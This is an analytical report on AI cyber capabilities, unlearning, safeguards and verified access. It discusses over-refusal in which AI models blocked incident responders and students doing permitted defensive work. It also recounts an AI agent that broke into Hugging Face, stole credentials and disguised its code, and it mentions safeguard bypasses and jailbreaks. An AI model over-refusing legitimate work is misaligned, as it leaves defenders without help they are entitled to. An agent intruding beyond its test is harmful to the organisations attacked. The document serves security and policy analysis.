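Gradient ascent alone erased the model's general knowledge along with its hacking knowledge. Adding a retain loss preserved the general knowledge, but the model's score on the computer security questions still fell from 65% to 37%. That drop should worry defenders, and the overall MMLU score doesn't reveal it. AGT-AO avoided the drop on this test. Its computer security score rose by three points, but that is only three questions out of 100, so unlearning probably didn't improve the model's knowledge.

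The original model had little knowledge to remove. A model that can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 44% corresponds to being able to answer about a quarter of the questions.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) change how a model interprets a question. A model turns each request into an internal pattern before it composes an answer, and they found that a standard method of safety training barely alters that pattern. For unlearning, their method, LIRA, trains a classifier to detect from the pattern whether a question concerns the forbidden subject. It then trains the model until the classifier can no longer separate those questions from others, retrains the classifier, and repeats. The layers that produce the answer then receive little information that the question was about hacking.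 The classifier's estimate replaces the forget loss in the objective, while the retain loss measures how far the model's answers to harmless questions drift from the original ones.

The experiments tested written answers as well as multiple choice. The table gives the changes for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. "Gradient difference" here means gradient ascent with a retain loss.

| Method | WMDP-cyber score | Loss on written hacking answers | Loss on general computing answers |
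|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 points | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 points | +35.5 | +1.9 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | +1.7 | 0.0 |

In the usual units, a 5.4 rise in loss means that each word of the right answer is about 220 times less likely, on average. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA lowered the quiz score by 22.2 points and raised the loss on written hacking answers by 10.5, again with no measurable harm to performance on general computing.

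The other two methods show that a multiple-choice score can be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. After gradient difference, the model could hardly have written a correct answer about hacking, but it still chose the right option on multiple-choice questions almost as often as before. RMU lowered the multiple-choice score most but raised the loss on written answers least, and some of the model's answers contained strings of nonsense. If multiple-choice and written tests of the same knowledge give such different results, neither is likely to predict whether a model can write a working exploit.

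### What the quiz leaves unmeasured

Neither team tested the unlearned models on defensive work. The jobs described so far would each need a test of their own.

| Job | What a test would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Confirming a reported flaw | How many real flaws the model can trigger, and how many false reports it wrongly confirms |
| Testing a patch | How many bad patches the model can break with a new input |
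| Writing a detection rule | How many variants of an attack the rule catches, and how often it flags normal traffic |

A low score on WMDP-cyber doesn't show that the model has lost these abilities. In the surname program, a model with no knowledge of hacking could still notice the missing length check and crash the program with a longer name. Specialised knowledge is more useful in the later steps of an exploit, where the attacker has to get past canaries and address randomisation. Unlearning might therefore remove the ability to carry out those steps but leave the ability to cause a crash. That would suit many defenders, but the published scores don't show whether it happens.

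A high score on the retained material doesn't show that the model has kept these abilities either. MMLU's security questions cover textbook concepts. A model could answer them all and still be unable to build a vulnerable copy of a website, attack it and work out which parts of the request a detection rule should match.

The tests also don't show whether the model has lost the knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of unlearning. At the first, the model stops expressing the knowledge in response to ordinary questions. At the second, its internal traces of the knowledge are weaker. At the third, true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one that never trained on the material. They consider true forgetting the minimum useful defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. They also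 conclude that tests such as WMDP are good at detecting the first level but can't certify that nobody could recover the knowledge, for example by retraining the model on a small amount of related text.

Easley and Farquhar acknowledge this limit. LIRA doesn't stop an attacker who can retrain the model, and they can't guarantee that dangerous knowledge is removed "rather than rendered inexpressible". If the knowledge is only hidden, an attacker who retrains a downloaded copy may recover it, but a penetration tester who uses the model through the developer's website cannot.

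Both teams also used models of seven to nine billion parameters. These models are far less capable than the systems that now write exploits on their own, so the results may not carry over to those systems.

### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8

Anthropic's models could find flaws well before they could exploit them reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits for about $4,000, and both worked only in a simplified test environment. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting it.

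The next model, Opus 4.7, came out in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. This means lowering them relative to its other abilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, read the company's test results as showing that the model was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it on cyber tasks. That pattern could come from a successful reduction or from general improvements that didn't help with hacking. To tell which, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the attempts to reduce its cyber capabilities.

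Anthropic intentionally avoided training the next two Opus models, 4.8 and 5, on cyber tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The Opus 4.8 system card compares that model with Opus 4.7, the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and Mythos Preview, the restricted model that did so well on ExploitBench. These results and the later ones for Opus 5 come from tests with Anthropic's classifiers switched off.

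| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench flags per attempt, out of 16 | 3.17 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox trials with at least partial control | 8.8% | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox trials with a full exploit | 0% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

CyberGym is the closest of these tests to triage. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a weakness in a real open-source project and must produce an input that triggers it. On a single try, Opus 4.8 came within five percentage points of Mythos Preview, although it completed only about an eighth as many Firefox exploits. Sonnet 4.6 completed no Firefox exploits but still reproduced nearly two-thirds of the CyberGym flaws. A model can therefore help a maintainer who needs a proof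 of concept even if it is nearly useless for taking over a browser. CyberGym contains only real flaws, so it doesn't measure how often these models would confirm a false report.

### Opus 5 beside Mythos 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. By then Mythos Preview had a successor, Mythos 5. In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports these results:

| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
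| OSS-Fuzz targets on which the model triggered a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | about 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. Anthropic's test of the same name uses about 830 OSS-Fuzz entry points in 228 projects. The model gets a fully patched program and one entry point, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and more for each further degree of control, up to 1.0 for redirecting what the program runs next. In the table, a score of 1.0 is a complete exploit, although on the ExploitBench ladder it is one step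 below running the attacker's code.

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at producing a crash without hints, so a defender who needs a crash to confirm a memory flaw or test its fix could use either model with similar results. Opus 5 completed fewer than a third as many exploits as Mythos 5, but the two completed only 17 in total. If they were equally good at completing exploits, a split at least this uneven would still happen by chance about one time in twenty.

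The Firefox test supports the same conclusion with larger numbers. Each model had 250 trials. It received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, chose one that looked usable, and tried to turn it into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The setup left out the sandbox that normally confines web pages, so a full exploit here would not be enough to take over a real user's machine. A model got partial credit for controlling a register, a small data store inside the processor.

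In this test, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at the early steps of exploitation but fell behind at the end. Opus 5 reached at least partial control in 218 trials and a full exploit in 131 of those (60%). Mythos 5 reached at least partial control in 225 trials and a full exploit in 221 of those (98%), and Opus 4.8 did so in 172 and 22 (13%). Anthropic concludes from these results that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but the test can't measure that because it supplies the crashes.

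How far Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 depended on the test. On ExploitBench, each model made 410 attempts, and Opus 5 produced three-quarters as many full exploits as Mythos 5. The two were also close on ExploitGym, where the model is given an input that triggers a known flaw and must use it to gain code execution. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six.

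A triage team that needs a working exploit to decide how urgent a flaw is would therefore have been worse off with Opus 5 than with Mythos 5, especially on targets that take a long time to exploit.

### Attacks on whole networks

CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with several dependent stages. Its simulated networks have monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Anthropic ran nine of its challenges, and Opus 5 completed about 72% as many as Mythos 5 did.

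The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On the first network, a company with little protection, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. The second was similar but had antivirus software on every machine and some other basic defences. No model the institute had tested by July had finished it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than the Mythos models, but completed fewer steps on average. The third network simulated an industrial control system. Opus 5 did not solve it, and only Mythos Preview had, in three of ten attempts.

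The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack a small, weakly secured company network once it had a way in. The networks had outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, and no defender responded to the agents. An attacker can often make progress in such networks without developing a new exploit, as at the university where ARTEMIS competed with professionals. This probably explains much of the difference from the Firefox results. It also suggests that a model weaker at writing exploits could still do much of an ordinary penetration test or break-in.

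Opus 5 also does well at proving flaws in web applications. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks AI models on 100 private practice targets, without giving them source code or hints. A target counts as solved only if the model completes all four steps, from the first break to the end of the attack. In late November, Opus 5 was first with 22 solved. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that Yu and colleagues gave to their testers, had 21 each. BB Arena sells practice targets for training AI models, so it has an interest in showing that they are hard. Even so, Opus 5, which Anthropic had not trained on cyber tasks, led a ranking that includes models from xAI, OpenAI, Meta and several Chinese companies.

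### How much the missing training explains

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is easier to interpret than the one with Mythos 5 because Anthropic avoided cyber tasks when it trained both Opus models. A change in that policy therefore can't explain why the number of exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the rise to general improvements, which fits Opus 5's other results. The model more than doubled its predecessor's score on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software tasks, and early users found it better at checking its work and persisting until it succeeded. It once traced a bug in a package manager to its root cause and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed. The same debugging ability is useful for both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

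Some of the gain on the Firefox test may have come from public information about the flaws, because Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, after Mozilla had repaired them. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, which uses fully patched programs. The share of targets with a crash doubled on that test.

Avoiding cyber training may not explain the whole gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because the two models also differ in other ways. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate outcome. But when it released Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the Mythos models as a new class with higher intelligence than Opus, and any difference in size or general training could affect how well a model finishes an exploit. Some gap between finding flaws and exploiting them is also normal, because a model has to trigger a flaw before it can exploit it. Opus 4.6 already had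 a wide gap between the two before Anthropic reported any attempt to hold back its models' cyber skills.

Comparing Opus 5 with the older Mythos Preview gives some evidence that the missing training mattered. Opus 5 triggered flaws on slightly more OSS-Fuzz targets (79.4% against 76.7%) but completed 4 exploits against Mythos Preview's 12. It also produced fewer full Firefox exploits (52.4% against 70.8%). Opus 5 is newer and matches Mythos 5 on many general tests, so weaker general ability is not an obvious explanation. On ExploitBench, however, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, with 10.14 flags per attempt against 9.90. Leaving cyber tasks out of training probably held back Opus 5's exploitation on some kinds of target, but on others it had caught up by July with Mythos Preview, a model from April.

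To measure the effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without cyber tasks, and test both versions on exploits and on defensive work. The unlearning experiments compare a model with an altered copy of itself but use quiz questions, while Anthropic tests exploits in models that differ from one another in many ways.

The Opus results do not show how a model would perform after successful unlearning. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web text and did not report erasing what the model learned there about hacking. Anthropic avoided teaching the skill directly, but the model acquired much of it anyway. This makes unlearning look harder, because a model that has lost its knowledge of exploits but can still read code, debug it and experiment may be able to work much of that knowledge out again. Erasing enough to prevent this could also damage the abilities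 defenders use to find and repair flaws.

### Opus 5.5

The gap closed within two months. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and reports in its system card that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks later and reports in its system card that the model equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test listed.

The only separate figures here are for CyScenarioBench. In *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*, an article for a Japanese security news site, 三村 (2026) reports scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 33.7% in July, so the test conditions must have changed, and only scores from the same round are comparable.

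Anthropic's statements about avoiding cyber tasks in training cover Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but not Opus 5.5. If the company also avoided them with Opus 5.5, general ability was enough to bring an Opus model level with Mythos 5.1, and leaving out the training delayed that very little. If it did train Opus 5.5 on cyber tasks, that training may account for part of the jump, though general ability had risen too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. Either way, a defender using Opus 5 in July had a model much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and by late September its successor no longer trailed the Mythos models at either.

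## Hugging Face, July 2026: investigators refused by their AI tools

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in to its own systems. The security team first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then used an open-weight model on the company's own machines. The investigators needed to read exploits that an attacker had already used, not write them.

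### The intrusion and the log

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack on the system that processes datasets uploaded by users. A malicious dataset made one of the company's machines run the intruder's code. The intruder then collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and used them over a weekend to reach several internal groups of servers. An AI agent carried out the whole attack. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agent had been running on OpenAI's models during a test of their hacking ability.

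Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and this system detected the break-in by connecting several signals. While stopping the attack, the team recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside server that the agent had used as a base. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. According to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the team reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

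The investigators had to work out what those actions had done. They needed a timeline, a list of every credential the agent had touched, and traces that would reveal the agent on other machines, such as file names or addresses. They also had to separate real damage from decoys and thousands of failed attempts. At one minute per action, one analyst would need about 293 hours, more than seven working weeks. Many actions would take longer to analyze because the agent had split up and encrypted its code. Until the list was complete, a stolen credential that nobody had noticed might still work.

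### The refusals and the switch

The team first sent the material to leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include the attacker's real commands and exploit code. Hugging Face says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The disclosure doesn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* both identify them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to noze, the safeguards treated analyzing how an exploit works the same as launching one.

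The models that refused may still have had the skill. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports that Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, scored zero on the Firefox exploit test that Mythos 5 usually passed. It attributes the zero to classifiers in front of the model. When a classifier is triggered, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, but a researcher from SANS, a security training organisation, found that it also happened with ordinary defensive work such as incident response and basic forensics.

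The companies had a recent reason to be strict. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that in June the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. A company that faces a penalty like that for helping an attacker, but nothing comparable for refusing a defender, will tend to block doubtful requests.

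The team turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. It ran on Hugging Face's machines and deciphered most of the agent's encrypted code, and AI agents analyzed the full log. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company, which would be a reason to use a local model even if no provider blocked requests.

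### What the switch cost

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) drew on a first-hand account from the responders. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote it, called the refusals "response friction" in a piece for SANS. He thinks they deserve more attention than the break-in, but neither he nor Hugging Face, in its disclosure, says how long they delayed the response. The claim that AI analysis took hours instead of days compares it with the usual methods, so it doesn't measure that delay either.

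The agent's last recorded action was on 13 July, after the team had cut its network access, and by 16 July Hugging Face could describe how it had analysed the log. If the team began that analysis after cutting off the agent, the failed attempt, the switch and the main analysis together took no more than about three days. The delay doesn't seem to have left stolen credentials usable for long. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials OpenAI had found by the time OpenAI contacted it on 20 July to have them revoked, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

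Few companies could have switched so easily. Hugging Face works with open models every day and had the hardware and staff to run a large one at short notice. A hospital in the same position might have spent those three days finding a suitable machine. On 20 July the company published a guide to preparing for this, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the post-mortem, it likewise recommended that organisations choose and test an open-weight model in advance.

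People drew different lessons from the refusals. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that responders can't have their tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" in the middle of an incident. His business depends on open models, so he has an interest in that argument. In its disclosure, the company was more restrained, calling the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and saying that it was sharing its feedback with the providers. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its access programme for vetted defenders.

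Another team had the same problem. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's security requests, including one to scan a program called OpenWorker for flaws.

### The Defensive Refusal Bias study

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 2,390 requests that students had made to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Of the three models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%.

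| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Contains an attack term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack term | 11.2% |
| States authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Does not state authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
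| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with an attack term. However, the rates in the table imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained one, so roughly seven in eight refusals went to students who had used none. Campbell and colleagues also found that the listed terms and statements of authorisation predicted refusals poorly, while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them well. They conclude that the models react to a request's general resemblance to harmful material, which a defender can't avoid by choosing different words.

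Stating authorisation nearly doubled the refusal rate. Removing those statements while keeping the technical content lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign. The highest rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both an attack term and a statement of authorisation, but judging from the other figures, there were only about ten of these.

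The zero for log analysis differs from Hugging Face's experience partly because of how the researchers sorted the requests. A program assigned each request to the first task whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last. The program would have counted a request to examine a log for signs of an exploit as vulnerability assessment. The log analysis group therefore contained only requests that matched none of the other tasks, whereas Hugging Face's log was full of real attack code.

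The study probably overstates how often the models refused. The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful explanation of malware might well contain. In a sample of 200 answers, the phrase search marked 50% as refusals, while human reviewers marked only 35%. Campbell and colleagues accept that their rates are upper bounds. The error probably affects questions about malware and exploits more than others, so it may inflate the 2.72 figure too. That figure also compares different requests, not the same requests with and without the terms, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

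Not every request was clearly defensive. In one example from the paper, a student who wanted to help train a team asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student's purpose was legitimate, but the program would be an attack tool, so refusing to write it was not obviously a mistake.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about Fable 5 or its successors. The study also used single requests, while an investigator can rephrase a question after a refusal. AI agents may be worse off, because they often have nobody to ask for help. If an agent needs answers to ten requests and each has an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, it has about a 73% chance of at least one refusal. In practice, refusals cluster around similar requests, so some investigations would meet several and others none. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service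 for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), by the study's lead author, adds that models seemed slightly more willing to help when a student described damage that had already happened, but the effect disappeared if the request also contained attack terms.

### Reading an exploit and writing one

An investigator reads an exploit by working out which flaw it uses, what the attacker meant it to do and whether it worked. Suppose the log of the program that asks for a surname shows an 80-character name ending in what looks like a memory address. The investigator can see that the name overflowed the space for 20 characters, and that the attacker probably meant the ending to replace the return address. If the next entries show that the program crashed, the attempt probably failed, but if they show that it started a command shell, the attacker had taken control.

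The person who wrote that name had the harder job, because they had to climb the exploitation ladder. The investigator already has the finished exploit and a record of what it did.

Code found during an investigation can still be hard to read. The agent had disguised its code, and pieces of the test it was trying to solve were scattered across Hugging Face's servers. The team had a model that was willing to help, but Rob Lee writes that they could not tell this test code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and rebuilt about a third of their infrastructure from clean copies.

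Understanding much of the log probably required little knowledge of exploits. The agent got in through flaws in the dataset system, but noze says it moved between machines by misusing credentials. A model that understands how companies manage their servers could make sense of many of those steps even if it couldn't write an exploit.

GLM 5.2 was not known as a leading exploit writer either. In June, eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that the model had done well in independent tests of finding vulnerabilities and investigating attacks. The tests did not show that it could match the Mythos models at writing exploits. Its successor, GLM-5.3, is much closer to matching them. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits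 on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The study also notes that defenders can benefit from these abilities.

Hugging Face's experience therefore doesn't show what investigators would lose if developers removed only the skill of writing exploits. They might lose very little, depending on the method of removal. Leaving exploit-writing exercises out of training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, shouldn't much harm a model's ability to explain an existing exploit. Unlearning could do more harm, because the material it erases often includes descriptions of hacking techniques, which a model needs to identify the techniques used in an attack. Answering the WMDP-cyber quiz is closer to reading an exploit than to writing one, so an unlearning method that greatly lowered a model's score on the quiz might make the model useless to investigators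 but leave it able to work out an exploit by trial and error for a determined attacker.

A developer that relies on blocking could also let its models read exploits but not write them. However, attackers have to read exploits too. If someone has copied an exploit and can't get it to run, a model's explanation might be all they need to repair it.

### Visible refusals and silent errors

Because the models refused, the team knew that it had no analysis and looked for another tool. A model that lacked the skill might have overlooked an exploit or described it as harmless, and the team might have believed the answer.

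According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the team recovered after decoding the agent's messages. If the messages held 100 secrets, a company relying on the search would have replaced 25 credentials and left the other 75 for the intruder to use, with no warning that any were missing. The search failed because it could not decode the messages, which is a general programming problem. But a model that no longer recognised exploits could leave similar gaps in a timeline or a list of affected machines.

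Investigators would notice some of the gaps left by removing the skill. A model without it might admit that it doesn't understand a piece of code, and some of the unlearned models in Easley and Farquhar's experiments wrote strings of obvious nonsense. Refusals can also be hard to spot. Campbell and colleagues counted vague, general advice as a kind of refusal, and warn that an automated defender could be refused halfway through a job and still report it as complete.

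The difference matters when an organisation tests its tools before an incident, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends. A few samples of real attack code will usually show whether a provider blocks this kind of work. To detect a missing skill, the organisation needs samples, including disguised ones, that experts have already analysed, and someone who can check the model's answers against the experts' analysis.

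## Verified access: one model, different permissions

The commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face's investigators probably had the skill to do so. Under verified access, a developer can lift the safeguards behind such refusals for defenders it has vetted. In the clearest example, Anthropic sells the same underlying model as both Claude Fable, which has strict safeguards, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer.

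### Two names for one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic has kept this arrangement through version 5.2, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes.

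Defenders have good reason to want Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. The test measures finding flaws, so it doesn't show how much Mythos adds when a defender needs an exploit.

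Anyone with a Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos without verification through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* introduced this option, along with $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. These customers get help finding and fixing flaws, but no general permission to write exploits.

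### Four categories of cyber use

In July, Anthropic published the categories that determine what Fable 5's classifiers block. "Dual use" means that an activity can serve both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading security software, copying stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, bug bounties, exploit development, moving between machines, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
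| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic puts penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development in the second category because they imitate what attackers do and differ only in who does them and with what authorisation. It accepts that security professionals do this work daily, but says it will block such requests "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors."

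Another reason Anthropic blocks exploit development is that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a patch, and a model that automates this step would save them the work. Anthropic is more lenient about finding flaws because it believes defenders gain more than attackers when somebody reports a flaw responsibly.

Anthropic judges that prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, but concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading security software. A threat-led test under DORA has to imitate real attackers, so it could easily require such evasion.

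The July list describes what Anthropic intends the classifiers to do, which can differ from what they do in practice. It counts incident response and log analysis as benign, yet Hugging Face's investigators were blocked while doing this kind of work the same month. By October, Anthropic included incident response and malware analysis in the work for which defenders could apply to have fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work", so a defender without verification can't rely on being allowed to do everything the July list counts as benign.

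### The safety margin

Many of these blocks are deliberate. Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to stop requests that are probably harmless as well as those that look dangerous. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In an invented example, a model receives 10,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the attackers' requests and 500 of the 9,900 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the attackers' requests and 3,000 of the legitimate ones. The wide margin blocks nine more attack requests and 2,500 more legitimate ones, or nearly 280 for each extra attack request. That might be justified if the nine requests would have led to serious break-ins, but most of the burden falls on defenders.

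The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only slightly, so if the margin is wide, they let through requests that were probably harmless anyway, and the dangerous ones stay blocked.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, given at Fable 5's launch, offers little reassurance to a security team because the average includes people who use Fable for essays and spreadsheets.

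Anthropic has since made the classifiers more precise. Pogorelec writes that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If that is right and the requests were similar, more than half of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks stopped nothing dangerous.

### What the safeguards take away

Anthropic ran several of its exploit tests on Claude Opus 4.8 twice, once with the default safeguards off and once with them on. The results in the model's system card are the best available measure of what defenders lose when safeguards block exploit work.

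| Test of Opus 4.8 | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced from a description (CyberGym) | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| Firefox trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 0% |
| Firefox trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 0% |
| OSS-Fuzz targets where the model's best result was a write outside the permitted memory | 18.1% | 4.9% |

On CyberGym, the test closest to triage, the safeguards reduced the number of flaws the model reproduced from about 1,190 to about 15. According to the system card, Anthropic doesn't block vulnerability detection by default on this model, only riskier work such as exploit development. But the classifier stopped almost every attempt to reproduce a known flaw, even though CyberGym doesn't require control over memory.

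For triage, the effect is close to having no model at all. In the earlier example, a detector produced 140 reports, of which 45 were real. A model that reproduces 78.8% of real flaws would supply a PoC for about 35 of them. Only about 9% of the remaining reports would be real, so the maintainer could safely leave them until last. A model that reproduces 1.0% would probably supply no PoC for any of the 45. The maintainer would learn nothing from the missing PoCs, because 32% of the unproved reports would still be real.

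The safeguards have also become stricter. Opus 4.7 reproduced fewer CyberGym flaws than Opus 4.8 with safeguards off (73.1%) but more with them on (7.1%). An unverified defender who switched to Opus 4.8 would have got less help, even though the newer model is more skilled.

The OSS-Fuzz result held up better, perhaps because the model starts with no description of a flaw and the work looks more like ordinary bug hunting. Real users might also do better than an automated test, since they can reword a request or do the blocked step by hand. But Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8 is unlikely to help them, because Opus 4.8 will probably block PoC requests too if it has the same safeguards on.

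### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started lifting these blocks for vetted users in April 2026. At first, its Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access, which covered a wide range of work. On 2 September, Anthropic told one company in an approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming (imitating an attacker to test an organisation's defences) or bug bounty work by default.

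In October Anthropic merged the programme with Project Glasswing and split it into three tiers. The rules below come from Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, triage and validation of flaws | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research on the most severe techniques |
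| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| User limit | None by default; an individual's access covers only that person | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos. Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, and election interference. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from some permitted work.

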